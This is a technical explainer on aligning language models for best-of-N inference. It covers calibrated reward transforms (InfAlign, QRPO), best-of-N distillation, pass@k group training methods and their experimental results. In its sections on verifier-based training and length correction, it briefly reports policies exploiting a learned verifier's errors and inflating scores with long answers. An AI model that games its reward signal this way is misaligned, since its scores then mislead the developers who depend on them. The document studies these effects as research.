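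The last row of the table shows the opposite problem. The function −e^(−10u) needs no rescaling, since it runs from −1 to almost 0, but at the same β it gives a much smaller divergence than the identity does. The policy needs only a small divergence to avoid the bottom of the range, and above that the transformed reward barely increases. Comparing the two transforms at the same β, such as 0.05, would therefore mainly reflect their difference in divergence.

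### Why a small β makes fixed transforms alike

Matrenok and colleagues prove in an appendix to the QRPO paper that the choice of transform stops mattering as β approaches zero. This holds for smooth, strictly increasing functions on [0, 1] that are finite at u = 1 and have a positive slope there. If two such functions are rescaled to have the same slope at u = 1, the KL divergence between their optimal policies goes to zero.

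When β is small, the optimal policy puts nearly all its responses close to the top of the range, u = 1. Any smooth function is approximately linear over such a short interval, and adding a constant to it doesn't change the policy, so the policy depends almost entirely on the slope s at u = 1. The distance of a response from the top, 1 − u, approximately follows an exponential distribution with mean β/s.

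Keeping β/s the same therefore converts β from one transform to another. The slope s at the top is 1 for both the identity and the logarithm, so they use the same β. After division by e^10, e^(10u) has slope 10 and needs a β ten times as large as the identity's. Without that division, its slope is about 220,000. The function −e^(−10u) has a slope of only 0.00045 at the top, so it starts to behave like the others only at values of β far below those that developers normally use.

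The rule fails at moderate β. At 0.636 nats, the rescaled e^(10u) needs a β only 1.4 times the identity's, whereas the rule predicts ten times. The rule also gives no answer for some pairs of functions. If both slopes are zero at the top, Matrenok and colleagues compare the first nonzero higher derivative. But if the first nonzero derivative has a different order for each function, as with the identity and the S-shaped transform for the middle of three samples, no constant factor converts one β into the other.

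Their proof says that the divergence between the two policies shrinks in proportion to β, with coefficient g″(1) − f″(1) for rescaled functions f and g. Swapping f and g changes the sign of this coefficient, but a KL divergence can't be negative in either order, so the coefficient must be zero. Including a term that the proof leaves out does make it cancel, and the leading term is then

(5/2)·(f″(1) − g″(1))²·β²

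The policies therefore converge faster than the paper states. The second derivative also shows which transforms take longest to converge. An exponential rescaled to have slope 1 at the top has second derivative t there, so a steeper exponential (larger t) needs a smaller β before its policy matches the identity's.

The same reasoning explains why an exponential with a fixed t loses its advantage as the budget grows. The table compares win rates after best-of-4 at the earlier divergence and at 3 nats:

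| Transform | 0.636 nats | 3 nats |
|---|---|---|
| log u | 80.0% | 98.2% |
| u | 82.6% | 98.2% |
| e^(10u) | 89.6% | 98.6% |
| Fixed point for best-of-4 | 89.9% | 99.5% |

At 3 nats, a response from the identity policy is on average less than two percentiles below the top. Over that distance, e^(10u) changes by only 17% and is nearly linear, so its lead over the identity shrinks from 7 points to 0.4.

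The fixed-point transform keeps its advantage because its shape changes with β. Its slope depends on F(u), which rises from 0 to 1 over the range of the policy's own responses, so the transform stays curved over that range however narrow it becomes. The invariance result doesn't apply here because it assumes the function stays fixed as β shrinks. An exponential e^(tu) can recover most of the difference if t increases as β shrinks. For example, e^(100u) has a win rate of 99.3% at 3 nats.

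These comparisons assume exact training. Matrenok and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that the logarithm performed slightly worse than the identity, even though the two should give nearly the same policy at small β. They attribute such differences to how each transform affects the course of optimisation.

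## Training a policy on the transformed reward

Exact training is infeasible for a real language model, so developers approximate it. Balashankar and colleagues use reinforcement learning. Developers can instead fit the policy to stored responses by regression, which works because the distribution of ranks is known in advance.

### The procedure

Balashankar and colleagues call their full method InfAlign-CTRL, for "calibrate-and-transform reinforcement learning". It has six steps:

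1. Choose a transform Φ for the selection rule, a number K of reference scores per prompt, and a penalty strength β.
2. For each training prompt, draw K responses from the reference policy, score them with the reward model and store the sorted scores.
3. Draw a response from the policy in training, score it, and find its estimated rank û among the stored scores for that prompt.
4. Replace the score with Φ(û).
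5. Update the policy with PPO, using Φ(û) as the reward and subtracting the KL penalty. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until training ends.
6. Go back to the reference policy, train again with other values of β, and plot each policy's win rate after selection against its KL divergence.

PPO draws responses from the current policy and compares each one's reward with a learned estimate of the expected reward. It then makes responses that score above the estimate more likely and the others less likely. It limits the size of each update because a large change based on a small batch can damage the policy.

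Only step 4 is specific to the selection rule. The method does not modify PPO, so it could use another reinforcement learning algorithm instead. Step 6 makes it possible to compare methods at the same divergence.

A common way to include the penalty is to subtract β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) from the reward of each response. With the transform e^(10u)/e^10, a response at the 95th percentile has a reward of 0.61. If β = 0.29 and the policy already gives this response three times its reference probability, the penalty is 0.32 and the net reward is 0.29. At the exact optimum, every response has the same net reward, which is 0.22 here. Training should therefore keep raising the response's probability until it is about 3.7 times the reference probability.

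### Signs of trouble

A steep transform can give PPO almost no learning signal because it puts most rewards close to zero. With e^(10u) divided by e^10, 54% of the reference policy's responses have a reward below 0.01. With e^(64u) divided by e^64, which suits best-of-32, 93% do, so eight responses to the same prompt all fall below 0.01 more than half the time. The few high rewards dominate the updates, because the top 5% of reference responses account for 39% of the total reward under e^(10u) and 96% under e^(64u). If most rewards in a batch are close to zero, a developer could start with a smaller t and raise it once the policy reaches the upper ranks more often.

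Later in training, many responses may beat all K stored scores, so their rewards saturate. If the share of these responses rises well above the 1% expected at the start for K = 100, the reference scores no longer cover the policy's range. Matrenok and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their rank-based method.

The KL estimate is also worth monitoring, though some noise is normal. For a policy that matches best-of-4, the true divergence is 0.64 nats, and the log-ratio of a response's probabilities under the policy and the reference model has a standard deviation of at least 0.75. An estimate from a batch of 64 responses therefore has a standard error of at least 0.09 nats. If the estimate jumps by half a nat between batches, the policy has probably changed abruptly.

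A steady estimate of KL can also be misleading. Gui and colleagues note that KL is very hard to estimate from a finite sample of text, and that training against the estimate can exploit its errors. In their experiments, response length varied widely between models without a matching change in estimated KL, so length is worth tracking separately.

A developer can also use the stored scores to check how much of a policy's divergence was needed to produce its ranks. The policy's divergence is at least as large as the divergence of its ranks, which the developer can estimate from a histogram of û. If the ranks look like those of best-of-4, 0.64 nats would have been enough to produce them. If the measured divergence is 3 nats, the other 2.4 came from changes, perhaps in style or length, that did not improve the rank.

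The quality of single responses can also collapse. Some loss is expected with a steep transform, but exact training on any increasing transform shifts probability towards higher-reward responses, so it can't push the standard win rate below 50%. If the win rate is below 50% under the training reward model, the optimisation has failed, and a different transform won't necessarily help.

### Fitting the policy by regression

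PPO has to generate new responses throughout training. QRPO, the regression method of Matrenok and colleagues, can use a fixed dataset instead. It starts from the closed-form solution, which gives the right probability for every response:

β·log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) = Φ(u) − β·log Z

Z = ∫₀¹ exp(Φ(u)/β) du

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Because ranks are uniform under the reference policy, Z is the same for every prompt. It is β(e^(1/β) − 1) for the identity transform and β/(β + 1) for the logarithm. For an exponential or a fixed-point transform, a developer can compute Z numerically once for each β.

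Everything in the equation is now known except the policy, so QRPO minimises the squared difference between the two sides:

loss = (Φ(û) − β·log Z − β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)))²

Each term of the loss needs only one response and its score. The response can come from the reference policy, another model or a person.

Take the identity with β = 0.1. Then Z is about 2,200 and β·log Z is about 0.77, so only responses above the 77th percentile gain probability:

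| Rank of the response | Target probability, relative to the reference policy |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.07 times |
| 0.77 | unchanged |
| 0.80 | 1.4 times |
| 0.95 | 6.1 times |
| 1.00 | 10 times |

The top 23% of reference responses end up with 90% of the probability.

Earlier regression methods eliminate Z by subtracting the equation for one response from the equation for another. However, this constrains only the ratio between the two responses' probabilities. Suppose the responses are at the 95th and 99th percentiles. With β = 0.1, their probabilities should rise to 6.1 and 9.1 times their reference values. A pairwise loss requires only that the second multiple be 1.5 times the first, which can also hold if both probabilities fall and the lost probability goes to responses outside the dataset.

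QRPO can run into a similar problem when β is small. Matrenok and colleagues tracked a preference dataset in which the preferred responses had an average rank of about 0.91 and the rejected ones about 0.45. With β = 0.1, the preferred responses eventually became more likely and the rejected ones less likely. With β = 0.01 or less, both became less likely. The theory predicts this, because the threshold is then at least 0.95, which is above both averages. The model has to generalise from responses it should avoid, and the data doesn't control which other responses gain probability. These models improved quickly at first and later degraded sharply.

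Even so, their best chat results came from this regime, with β = 0.0003. The target for a response with û = 0 is then a log-ratio of about −3,300, which no useful model could match, so the trained policy must have stopped far from the closed-form solution. Matrenok and colleagues consider such a small β risky for a model with many uses, because tests on one task would not reveal worse performance on the others.

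A transform for best-of-N also raises the threshold above which training makes a response more likely. At a KL divergence of 0.636 nats, this threshold is the 68th percentile for the identity and the 85th for e^(10u). If the training data come from the reference policy, training with e^(10u) would make only 15% of the examples more likely. Matrenok and colleagues' method allows such a transform, but they left most of the study of transforms to future work.

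### What the QRPO experiments show

Matrenok and colleagues compared QRPO with three methods that learn from pairs. DPO fits the policy to which response won, SimPO is a variant that adjusts for length, and REBEL fits the difference between the two rewards. They trained 225 models with each method and used validation data to choose which to report. On AlpacaEval 2, a judge model compares responses with those of a fixed baseline model. These are the win rates after a correction for the judge's preference for longer answers:

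| Starting model and training data | Before training | DPO | SimPO | REBEL | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 18.1% | 47.7% | 49.2% | 46.3% | 50.6% |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 18.1% | 39.4% | 47.0% | 39.5% | 49.8% |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 27.6% | 42.1% | 44.0% | 40.7% | 44.4% |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 27.2% | 38.8% | 38.8% | 31.5% | 38.8% |

QRPO had the highest length-corrected win rate on Llama and roughly matched the best alternative on Mistral. Without the correction, its win rate on Mistral with Magpie-Air was 46.6%, compared with almost 50% for both DPO and SimPO. On Llama with UltraFeedback, its uncorrected win rate was 65.6%, nearly 16 points above the corrected one, which suggests that long answers raised the score.

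On LeetCode programming problems, the average share of tests passed rose from 20.9% to 32.7% with QRPO and to 30.2% with DPO. QRPO's 2.5-point lead is small given the reported uncertainties of 1.0 and 1.4 points. REBEL reached 26.1% and SimPO 22.3%. This task suits QRPO because the score is a pass rate, and turning it into a preference between two programs discards how much better one is.

*Apertus* (2025), the report on a family of open multilingual language models, describes using QRPO with ten reference responses per prompt. The developers found that QRPO performed similarly to DPO at 8 billion parameters and better at 70 billion.

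All of these tests score single responses. They support training with ranks and regression, but they don't measure whether a steep transform would improve best-of-N. The only comparison of transforms is the preliminary one mentioned earlier, in which the logarithm did slightly worse than the identity. The logarithm is also awkward with few reference scores. With three, a median response has a one-in-eight chance of scoring below all of them, which gives û = 0 and a reward of minus infinity.

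### IPO as training on the identity

Several older methods aim at the same policies as calibrated training with a particular Φ. IPO corresponds to the identity. It never computes a rank, because it learns from pairs of responses in which one won. Let s(y) be log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), the log-ratio of a response. IPO minimises

(s(winner) − s(loser) − 1/(2β))²

Suppose both responses in each pair are independent draws from the reference policy. A response at rank u wins a share u of its comparisons, where its target is 1/(2β) above its opponent, and loses the rest, where its target is 1/(2β) below. The average target is therefore

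(u − (1 − u))/(2β) = (u − ½)/β

So s(y) equals u/β plus a constant, which is the solution for the identity. Many comparisons together replace the stored reference scores.

This depends on where the pairs come from. If another model wrote the responses, u becomes a rank among that model's responses. If people chose the winners, u is the probability that they prefer a response to a random alternative. When people disagree, this probability is less extreme than the response's rank under a reward model.

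### Distilling best-of-N into one sample

Best-of-N distillation trains a policy so that one sample from it is as good as the best of N reference samples. The target is therefore the exact solution for the logarithmic transformation with β = 1/(N−1). Three methods from 2024 approach this target in different ways.

Gui and colleagues call their method BoNBoN. For each prompt, they draw n responses from the reference policy and keep the best and the worst. One part of the loss is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the best response. The other is an IPO-style loss on the pair, with the target difference in log-ratios set to the average that best-of-n would produce. The average of log u is −1/n for the best response and −(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) for the worst. Multiplying the difference by n − 1 gives

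(n − 1)·(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1))

For n = 4 this is 5.5, so the best response should gain about 245 times as much probability as the worst. The developer doesn't have to choose β, because n determines it.

Supervised fine-tuning alone barely improved on the reference policy, and the pairwise loss alone tended to make very long responses more likely. The pairwise loss also has a slightly different solution from best-of-n. With n = 2, the best and worst responses are an ordinary pair, so the loss is IPO with β = ½ and leads to the policy for the identity transformation. The practical difference is small: its standard win rate is 65.7% instead of 66.7%. In tests with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the combined loss gave a better trade-off than DPO or IPO. At some settings with comparable win rates, DPO and IPO nearly doubled the average response length.

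BOND, by Sessa and colleagues, estimates ranks during training, using 16 reference samples per prompt in its basic form. It combines supervised fine-tuning on best-of-N responses with reinforcement learning on log û. The supervised part pushes the policy to cover all the responses best-of-N might return, while the reinforcement learning part concentrates it on the most likely good ones. In a summarisation test with N = 8, an equal mixture of the two raised ranks about as much as reinforcement learning alone and stayed close to the best-of-N distribution in both directions of KL divergence.

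BOND can also start with a small N and repeat the training. The best of two samples from a best-of-2 policy is the best of four from the original, so the effective N doubles each round. It compounds because each round ranks responses against the latest policy. Matrenok and colleagues show that if the reward stays fixed and only the reference policy changes, two rounds with the same β are equivalent to one round with half that β. Two rounds aimed at best-of-4 would then produce best-of-7, rather than the best-of-16 they produce when the ranks are recomputed.

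The practical version, J-BOND, uses only two comparison samples, drawn from a slowly moving average of the policy. It avoids the infinitely negative reward at û = 0 by giving −log 16, or −2.77, to a response that is worse than both samples and 0 to any other. The expected reward is −2.77·(1−u)², which matches log u at the median. Near the top it is flatter than the logarithm, so it distinguishes only weakly between good and excellent responses. Google DeepMind used J-BOND to train several open models, including Gemma 1.1.

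The closest of the three to InfAlign-CTRL comes from Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*. They use PPO to minimise the KL divergence from the policy to the best-of-N distribution, and show that this objective is never lower than

(N − 1)·E[log u] − KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Dividing the objective by N − 1 gives ordinary training on log u with β = 1/(N−1). They estimated u before training from about 200 reference samples per prompt, which amounts to calibration, though they don't call it that. For summarisation, they also fitted a smooth curve to the estimates. A larger N only weakens the penalty and requires no extra samples.

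When tested on writing positive film reviews, the method produced half the points on the best trade-off curve among the fine-tuning methods. In summarisation, it outperformed PPO on raw rewards at low sampling temperatures and matched it at high ones. Actual best-of-N sampling did better than any trained policy in both tasks, so distillation recovered only part of the benefit.

### Why a distilled policy is not prepared for selection

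Distillation moves the computation needed for selection from inference to training. Balashankar and colleagues note that it assumes users will not apply a selection rule to the finished model. InfAlign instead trains the policy to perform as well as possible when they do.

We can see the difference by comparing exact policies at 0.636 nats, each against a single sample from the reference policy:

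| Policy | One sample | Best of four samples |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 50% | 80% |
| Distilled best-of-4 (log u) | 80% | 94% |
| Trained for best-of-4 (e^(10u)) | 74% | 97% |

With one sample, the distilled policy does as well as best-of-4 from the reference policy. Selection still improves the distilled policy, but with four samples it loses 6% of comparisons, while the policy trained on e^(10u) loses about 3%. The distilled policy does worse here because it used much of its divergence to remove poor responses.

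## Training on groups of samples instead of a fixed transform

A fixed transform builds the effect of selection into the reward before training starts. Developers can instead measure that effect during training. They draw a group of responses from the current policy and adjust the policy to raise the expected score of the best one. Most of these methods maximise the expected best score rather than a win rate against the reference policy.

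### The transform for an expected score

The slope rule for win rates has a close relative for expected scores. Let Q(u) be the raw score of a response at rank u on the reference policy's scale. If we again move a small amount of probability, ε, from rank a to a higher rank b, the expected score of the selected response rises by

ε·∫ₐᵇ h(F(u))·Q′(u) du

The cost in KL divergence is the same as in the win-rate case, so the optimal transform has slope

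Φ′(u) = h(F(u))·Q′(u)

Q′(u) replaces h(u). The win rate is the special case in which a response's score is H(u), its chance of beating the opponent's selected response.

For best-of-N, the slope is N·F(u)^(N−1)·Q′(u). Per point of raw score, it simplifies to N·G(r)^(N−1), where G(r) is the share of the current policy's responses that score below r. An extra point at score r raises the maximum only if the other N − 1 samples all score lower, which has probability G(r)^(N−1). The reference policy now appears only in the KL penalty, so a group of samples from the current policy is enough to estimate the transform.

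With a right-or-wrong score there is only one gap to cross. The reward for a right answer exceeds the reward for a wrong one by

N·p^(N−1)

where p is now the probability that a single attempt fails. This is the derivative of pass@N, 1 − p^N, with respect to the success rate 1 − p. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, put it another way: the gradient of pass@N is the ordinary gradient multiplied by N and by the chance that N − 1 attempts all fail.

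In training for best-of-32, a prompt that the policy solves in 1% of attempts has about 23 times its ordinary weight. The factor falls to 1.2 at a 10% success rate and to 0.03 at 20%, where the prompt has almost no effect on training.

### Weights for right and wrong answers

Chow and colleagues derived several training methods from this objective in December 2024. In their general method, a verifier (a model that scores responses) selects the response. If the selected response earns a higher reward than usual, training raises its probability and lowers the probability of any response that the verifier would have scored higher, because such a response would have been selected instead. The policy can thus learn to avoid responses that the verifier overrates.

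When a checker both selects and judges, the gradient has an explicit form. For answers drawn by best-of-N from the current policy, the weights are

right answers: N·p^(N−1)/(1 − p^N)

wrong answers: N·p/(1 − p)

The lemma of Chow and colleagues adds the right-answer and wrong-answer terms, and the sum is exactly the gradient of pass@N. Their pseudocode subtracts the wrong-answer term, which fits their description of moving probability away from wrong answers but changes the objective. On each prompt, the expected update then has the same direction as the exact gradient but is (1 + p)/(1 − p) times as large, where p is the probability that an attempt fails. That factor is 3 when half the attempts fail and 19 when 90% fail. If the experiments followed the pseudocode, training gave hard prompts even more weight than pass@N does. A version that learns only from right answers, with the weight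 N·p^(N−1)·(1 − p)/(1 − p^N), gives the exact gradient.

The experiments used Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google. When a learned verifier chose among 32 answers to each problem in MATH, a set of competition questions, accuracy rose from 26.8% to 30.8%. Accuracy on a single answer also rose, from 22% to 26%. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same verifier's scores did poorly. The paper suggests that the policy may have exploited the verifier's errors.

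When training used the true answers instead of the verifier, pass@32 on MATH rose from 60.0% to 67.0%. The programming experiments used one set of problems for training and another, HumanEval, for testing. The version that learns only from right answers raised pass@16 on HumanEval from 61.6% to 67.1%, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it to 59.8%.

The gains depended on training with the same scorer that later selected the answer. Policies trained on true answers improved much less when the verifier was used for selection, and the policy trained with the verifier barely improved pass@N. A developer who plans to select with a learned reward model can't assume that training against a perfect checker will help as much.

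### Is the missing KL penalty a serious objection?

Without a KL term, this objective has a degenerate optimum, as Balashankar and colleagues point out, but Chow and colleagues did use a KL loss in their experiments. Its weight fell from 1.0 to 0.075 over 2,500 steps. The loss pulls the policy towards an anchor, which is a moving average of the policy itself. If the anchor moves 1% of the way to the current policy at each step, which is the usual reading of their setting, the original parameters make up less than 0.01% of the anchor after 1,000 steps. The loss therefore slows the policy's drift from the reference policy without limiting how far it can drift.

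When the score is only right or wrong, the objective also puts less pressure on the policy than the word "degenerate" suggests. A policy that solves a prompt in many different ways scores as well as one that always repeats a single solution, and the gradient nearly vanishes long before every attempt succeeds. A continuous score from a learned reward model is more dangerous, because the policy can always gain by concentrating on whatever scores highest.

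A developer can add a β·KL(π ‖ π_ref) term to a group method, so the objection applies to one objective, not the whole approach. It still matters for a model with many uses. Chow and colleagues report improvements on two held-out benchmarks, but both are mathematical, so the results don't show whether training damaged unrelated abilities.

### From a group of scores to transformed rewards

A group method has to estimate the effect of selection from a few samples, and the obvious estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose a policy solves a problem in 5% of attempts, so its pass@32 is 81%. If we draw eight attempts and put the observed success rate into the pass@32 formula, we get zero whenever all eight fail, which happens 66% of the time. Otherwise we get almost 100%, so the estimate averages 33%.

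*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) removes this bias by drawing n samples, where n is at least the number k that selection will use, and averaging over every subset of size k. The paper also proves that fewer than k samples can't give an unbiased estimate, because the expected value of any function of n right-or-wrong outcomes is a polynomial of degree at most n in the success rate, and pass@k has degree k.

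Take n = 4 and k = 2, and suppose four programs pass 20%, 40%, 50% and 90% of their tests. The program that scores 0.5 belongs to three pairs, whose best scores are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, so its transformed reward is their average, 0.633. We can also ask how much it improves on its partner. It adds 0.3 to the program that scores 0.2, 0.1 to the one that scores 0.4 and nothing to the best one, for an average of 0.133. Leaving out constant factors, the rewards are:

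| Raw score | Ordinary advantage | Average best score of its pairs | Average improvement on its partner | Centred version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.400 | 0.600 | 0.000 | −0.167 |
| 0.4 | −0.133 | 0.600 | 0.067 | −0.167 |
| 0.5 | 0.000 | 0.633 | 0.133 | −0.100 |
| 0.9 | 0.533 | 0.900 | 0.533 | 0.433 |

The ordinary advantage is the score minus the average of the other three. The last three columns give the same gradient on average, because they differ only by amounts that don't depend on the response being scored. Such an amount pushes all responses up or down equally, which has no effect on average because probabilities must sum to one, but it does affect how noisy the gradient is. Walder and Karkhanis use the improvement column in their main experiments because it varied less than their alternatives.

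This column also connects the group methods to the slope rule. A response's average improvement over the best of k − 1 others rises with its score r at the rate G(r)^(k−1), which is 1/k times the slope of the optimal transform. The group therefore gives a noisy estimate of the transform for the current policy.

### Results for different k

Walder and Karkhanis drew 16 samples per prompt and trained separate models for several values of k, with three runs each. These are the results on held-out problems for Gemma 2 9B on MATH and Llama 3.1 8B on programming:

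| Trained for | MATH, one attempt | MATH, 16 attempts | Programming, one attempt | Programming, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 22.2% | 42.6% | 67.4% | 72.8% |
| k = 4 | 21.3% | 47.1% | 64.3% | 77.8% |
| k = 8 | 20.7% | 48.4% | 63.6% | 79.3% |

A larger k lowers the score on a single attempt by one to four points and raises the score on 16 attempts by about six, a trade-off much like the one between the identity and e^(10u). Changing k during training can avoid most of this loss. A Gemma 2 model trained with k = 8 for 1,500 steps and k = 1 afterwards matched ordinary training on one attempt and outperformed it at every larger number of attempts.

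On the easier part of ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, there was no trade-off. Ordinary training of Gemma 2 9B stalled at 2% on one attempt and 8% on 16, while training with k = 8 reached 27% and 45%. The k = 8 model had solved 84% of the training puzzles at least once, compared with 12% under ordinary training, and the authors attribute the improvement to better exploration. When most prompts are still unsolved, training for the best of several samples can improve single-sample performance more than ordinary training does.

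### Centring the rewards

The improvement column in the example has no negative entries, so training on it raises the probability of good responses but never directly lowers that of bad ones. Whatever the policy happens to sample tends to become more likely. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues, 2026) showed how to fix this without introducing bias. For each response, the method takes the average best score of the groups that contain it and subtracts the average best score of the groups of the same size that leave it out. The results sum to zero in every batch, as in the last column of the table. The method, called MaxPO, needs at least k + 1 samples.

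At the end of training on Llama 3.2 3B, a measure of gradient noise was 77% lower with MaxPO than with the uncentred estimator. MaxPO's pass@256, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, was 2.4% higher on that model and 5.2% on Qwen2.5-Math 7B. Both policies trained with k = 2, so the gains at 256 attempts show that centring helped, but not whether it helps to match k to the number of attempts at use. Ordinary GRPO was competitive for very small numbers of attempts.

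In *The Best of N Worlds*, Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) had already derived the same transformed reward for continuous scores, which they call max@k, and extended it to batches that training uses more than once. After the first update, the policy is no longer the one that drew the samples. An exact correction multiplies the probability ratios between the two policies for all k responses in every subset. This takes too much computation, so they assume the ratios are close to 1 and keep only the first-order terms.

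They trained Qwen2.5-Coder 7B on 2,490 programming problems, with eight samples per problem and three passes over each batch. The score is the share of tests passed by the best of 128 attempts:

| Method | CodeContests | LiveCodeBench | LiveBench | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.710 | 0.598 | 0.241 | 0.226 | 0.619 |
| Estimator of Walder and Karkhanis | 0.647 | 0.530 | 0.227 | 0.200 | 0.484 |
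| Centred and normalised | 0.693 | 0.579 | 0.280 | 0.229 | 0.673 |
| With correction for reused batches | 0.718 | 0.616 | 0.278 | 0.255 | 0.710 |

The uncentred estimator made the model worse on all five benchmarks, and centring recovered most or all of the lost performance. Takashiro and colleagues show that the centred version in this table is MaxPO's reward divided by a standard deviation, so the two papers' results support each other.

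The advantage over ordinary training is less clear. In an appendix, Bagirov and colleagues report that plain GRPO with the same three passes reached 0.701 on CodeContests and 0.608 on LiveCodeBench, 1.7 and 0.8 points below their method. After four epochs instead of one, plain GRPO reached 0.627 on LiveCodeBench, above their one-epoch result. The choice of score had a much larger effect. Rewarding only programs that passed every test cut single-attempt accuracy on CodeContests from 21% to 9%, while rewarding the share of tests passed raised it to 26%.

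### Changing the advantages directly

Other methods adjust GRPO's advantages by a formula that isn't derived from an objective. Thrampoulidis and colleagues worked out which objective such methods maximise. With enough samples, a method that multiplies the ordinary gradient on a prompt by a function of the success rate q performs gradient ascent on the integral of that function. GRPO divides by the standard deviation √(q(1 − q)), so it maximises 2·arcsin(√q) instead of q.

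A method that Zhipeng Chen and colleagues proposed in 2025 applies the same normalisation to whole groups of k answers. By this analysis it maximises (2/k)·arcsin(√pass@k). The arcsine is increasing, so the best possible policy is the same as for pass@k, but training distributes its effort differently. For k = 8, the weights relative to a prompt with a 10% success rate are:

| Success rate | Exact pass@8 gradient | Arcsine version | GRPO |
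|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.9 | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| 10% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.6 |
| 90% | under 0.000001 | 0.001 | 1 |

The arcsine version keeps some signal on half-solved prompts, where the exact gradient has almost none. To restore more of that signal, Chen et al. also mixed in ordinary advantages, in a proportion that depends on the success rate. Formulas like these are easy to add to existing code, but they rely on right-or-wrong scores and correspond to an exact objective only when the group of samples is much larger than k.

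### Other selection rules and dependent attempts

Non-Linear GRPO, by Takakura and colleagues, extends the group approach beyond best-of-N. At each step, it takes the derivative of the whole objective with respect to the probability of each response. This derivative is the reward in Theorem 1 of InfAlign, evaluated at the current policy instead of at the optimum. The algorithm computes it by treating the sampled group as if it were the entire policy, then uses the resulting values in place of the rewards in an ordinary GRPO update.

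This method works for any selection rule whose derivative developers can compute, including rules that use the size of score gaps. It also keeps the penalty β·KL(π ‖ π_ref), which makes it the group method closest to InfAlign. However, it is biased because it treats eight samples as the whole policy. The same shortcut gave 33% instead of 81% in the pass@32 example, and the error can be large when N is well above the group size.

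Some of the difficulty appears to be unavoidable. *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* (Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli, 2026) proves that, for problems with finitely many states and actions, finding a nearly optimal policy for the best of K attempts takes about K times as many samples as ordinary reinforcement learning in the worst case. A rare success hardly changes the average of one attempt but can matter a lot over K attempts, so the learner has to estimate small probabilities more precisely.

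They also show that independent samples are not the best use of K attempts. Suppose a safe approach gives a reward of 0.5 with probability 0.8, a risky one gives 1 with probability 0.25, and we keep the better of two attempts. Trying each once gives 0.55 on average. Trying the safe approach first, then the risky one if it worked or the safe one again if it didn't, gives 0.58. In the worst cases they construct, policies that use the results of earlier attempts get about 24% more reward when K is large, and they need to track only the best result so far and the progress of the current attempt. Best-of-N can't get this gain because it draws samples independently, whether developers train with a fixed transform or with groups.

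### Comparing the two approaches

Exact versions of the two approaches lead to the same policy if they use the same objective and KL penalty. In both, β·log f(u) must equal the optimal transform plus a constant. The approaches differ in how they estimate that transform and in what happens before training converges.

Storing reference scores requires generating more responses at the start but fewer over a long training run. Suppose one method stores 100 scores per prompt and then generates one response per prompt in each epoch, while another generates a group of 16 per prompt in each epoch. After one epoch they have generated 101 and 16 responses per prompt. The totals are about equal after seven epochs, and after 80 they are 180 and 1,280. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of stored scores, because a group also provides 16 responses to learn from at each step. An unbiased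 group method for best-of-32 needs at least 32 samples per prompt, even in a short training run.

Groups are sampled from the current policy, so they stay informative after the stored scores saturate, and the slope of the transform adjusts without having to solve for F in advance. But on hard problems where answers are scored as right or wrong, most groups may contain only wrong answers and give no signal.

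The expected best score also depends on the scale of the raw scores, which calibration removes. For best-of-4 and a policy close to the reference, the optimal transform for the expected best score is 7 times as steep at the 95th percentile as at the median if scores are spread evenly, and 27 times as steep if they follow a normal distribution. For the win rate, it is 47 times as steep in both cases. The dependence on scale is usually desirable with an automatic checker, because its scores mean the same thing on every prompt. The case for calibration is stronger with a learned reward model.

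Developers can combine calibration with a group method by raising each response's calibrated reward u to the power N and using the result as its score. The expected best score then equals the InfAlign win rate, since u^N is the chance of beating the best of N reference responses. This would keep the common scale and let the transform adapt, but it would require both stored scores and groups of samples. Neither Balashankar and colleagues nor Walder and Karkhanis tried it.

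KL control is weakest in the published group experiments because of their settings, not the method. Bagirov and colleagues use β = 0.01 and penalise divergence from the previous policy rather than the reference policy, which limits each step but not the total drift. The main results compare policies after similar amounts of training, so they don't show whether a group method performs better at the same divergence. InfAlign makes this kind of comparison by plotting win rate against divergence.

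Researchers have compared group methods with ordinary reinforcement learning, with bonuses for more random output and with one another, mostly on mathematics and code tasks with automatic checkers. The experiments of Chow and colleagues, Walder and Karkhanis, Bagirov and colleagues and Takashiro and colleagues don't include a policy trained on a calibrated and transformed reward. Balashankar and colleagues compared their method with GRPO, but used GRPO's ordinary objective for a single response. None of these experiments compares a fixed transform with a group method that also trains for best-of-N.

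## Tests on helpfulness, summarisation and harmlessness data

The main evidence that a transformed reward improves best-of-N in practice comes from the InfAlign experiments. Balashankar and colleagues trained policies for three tasks and compared them with policies from four other training methods. The results mostly agree with the theory about which transform does best, but the gains are small enough that it matters how they were measured.

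### The data, the models and the judge

The helpfulness and harmlessness datasets come from Anthropic and have 44,000 and 42,000 training pairs, respectively. Each example in these two datasets contains a conversation between a person and an assistant, two possible replies, and a label showing which reply a human annotator preferred. The third dataset, TL;DR, contains Reddit posts with pairs of summaries to compare.

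All the models are from Google's PaLM 2 family, released in 2023. The reference policy is a PaLM-2 S model fine-tuned on the preferred responses, and each task has its own reward model of the same size. Calibration used 100 reference responses per prompt. PPO then trained policies with β between 0.01 and 0.09, which gave each method a curve of win rate against KL divergence.

The judge was a larger model, PaLM-2 M, trained on the same preference datasets. It scored one response from each side of a comparison, and the response with the higher score won. On pairs with human labels, its choice matched the annotator's 77.7% of the time for helpfulness, 77.0% for harmlessness and 76.4% for summarisation. Balashankar and colleagues point out that two people often agree less than 77% of the time on these tasks.

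The rival methods are PPO on uncalibrated scores, IPO, BoNBoN and BOND.

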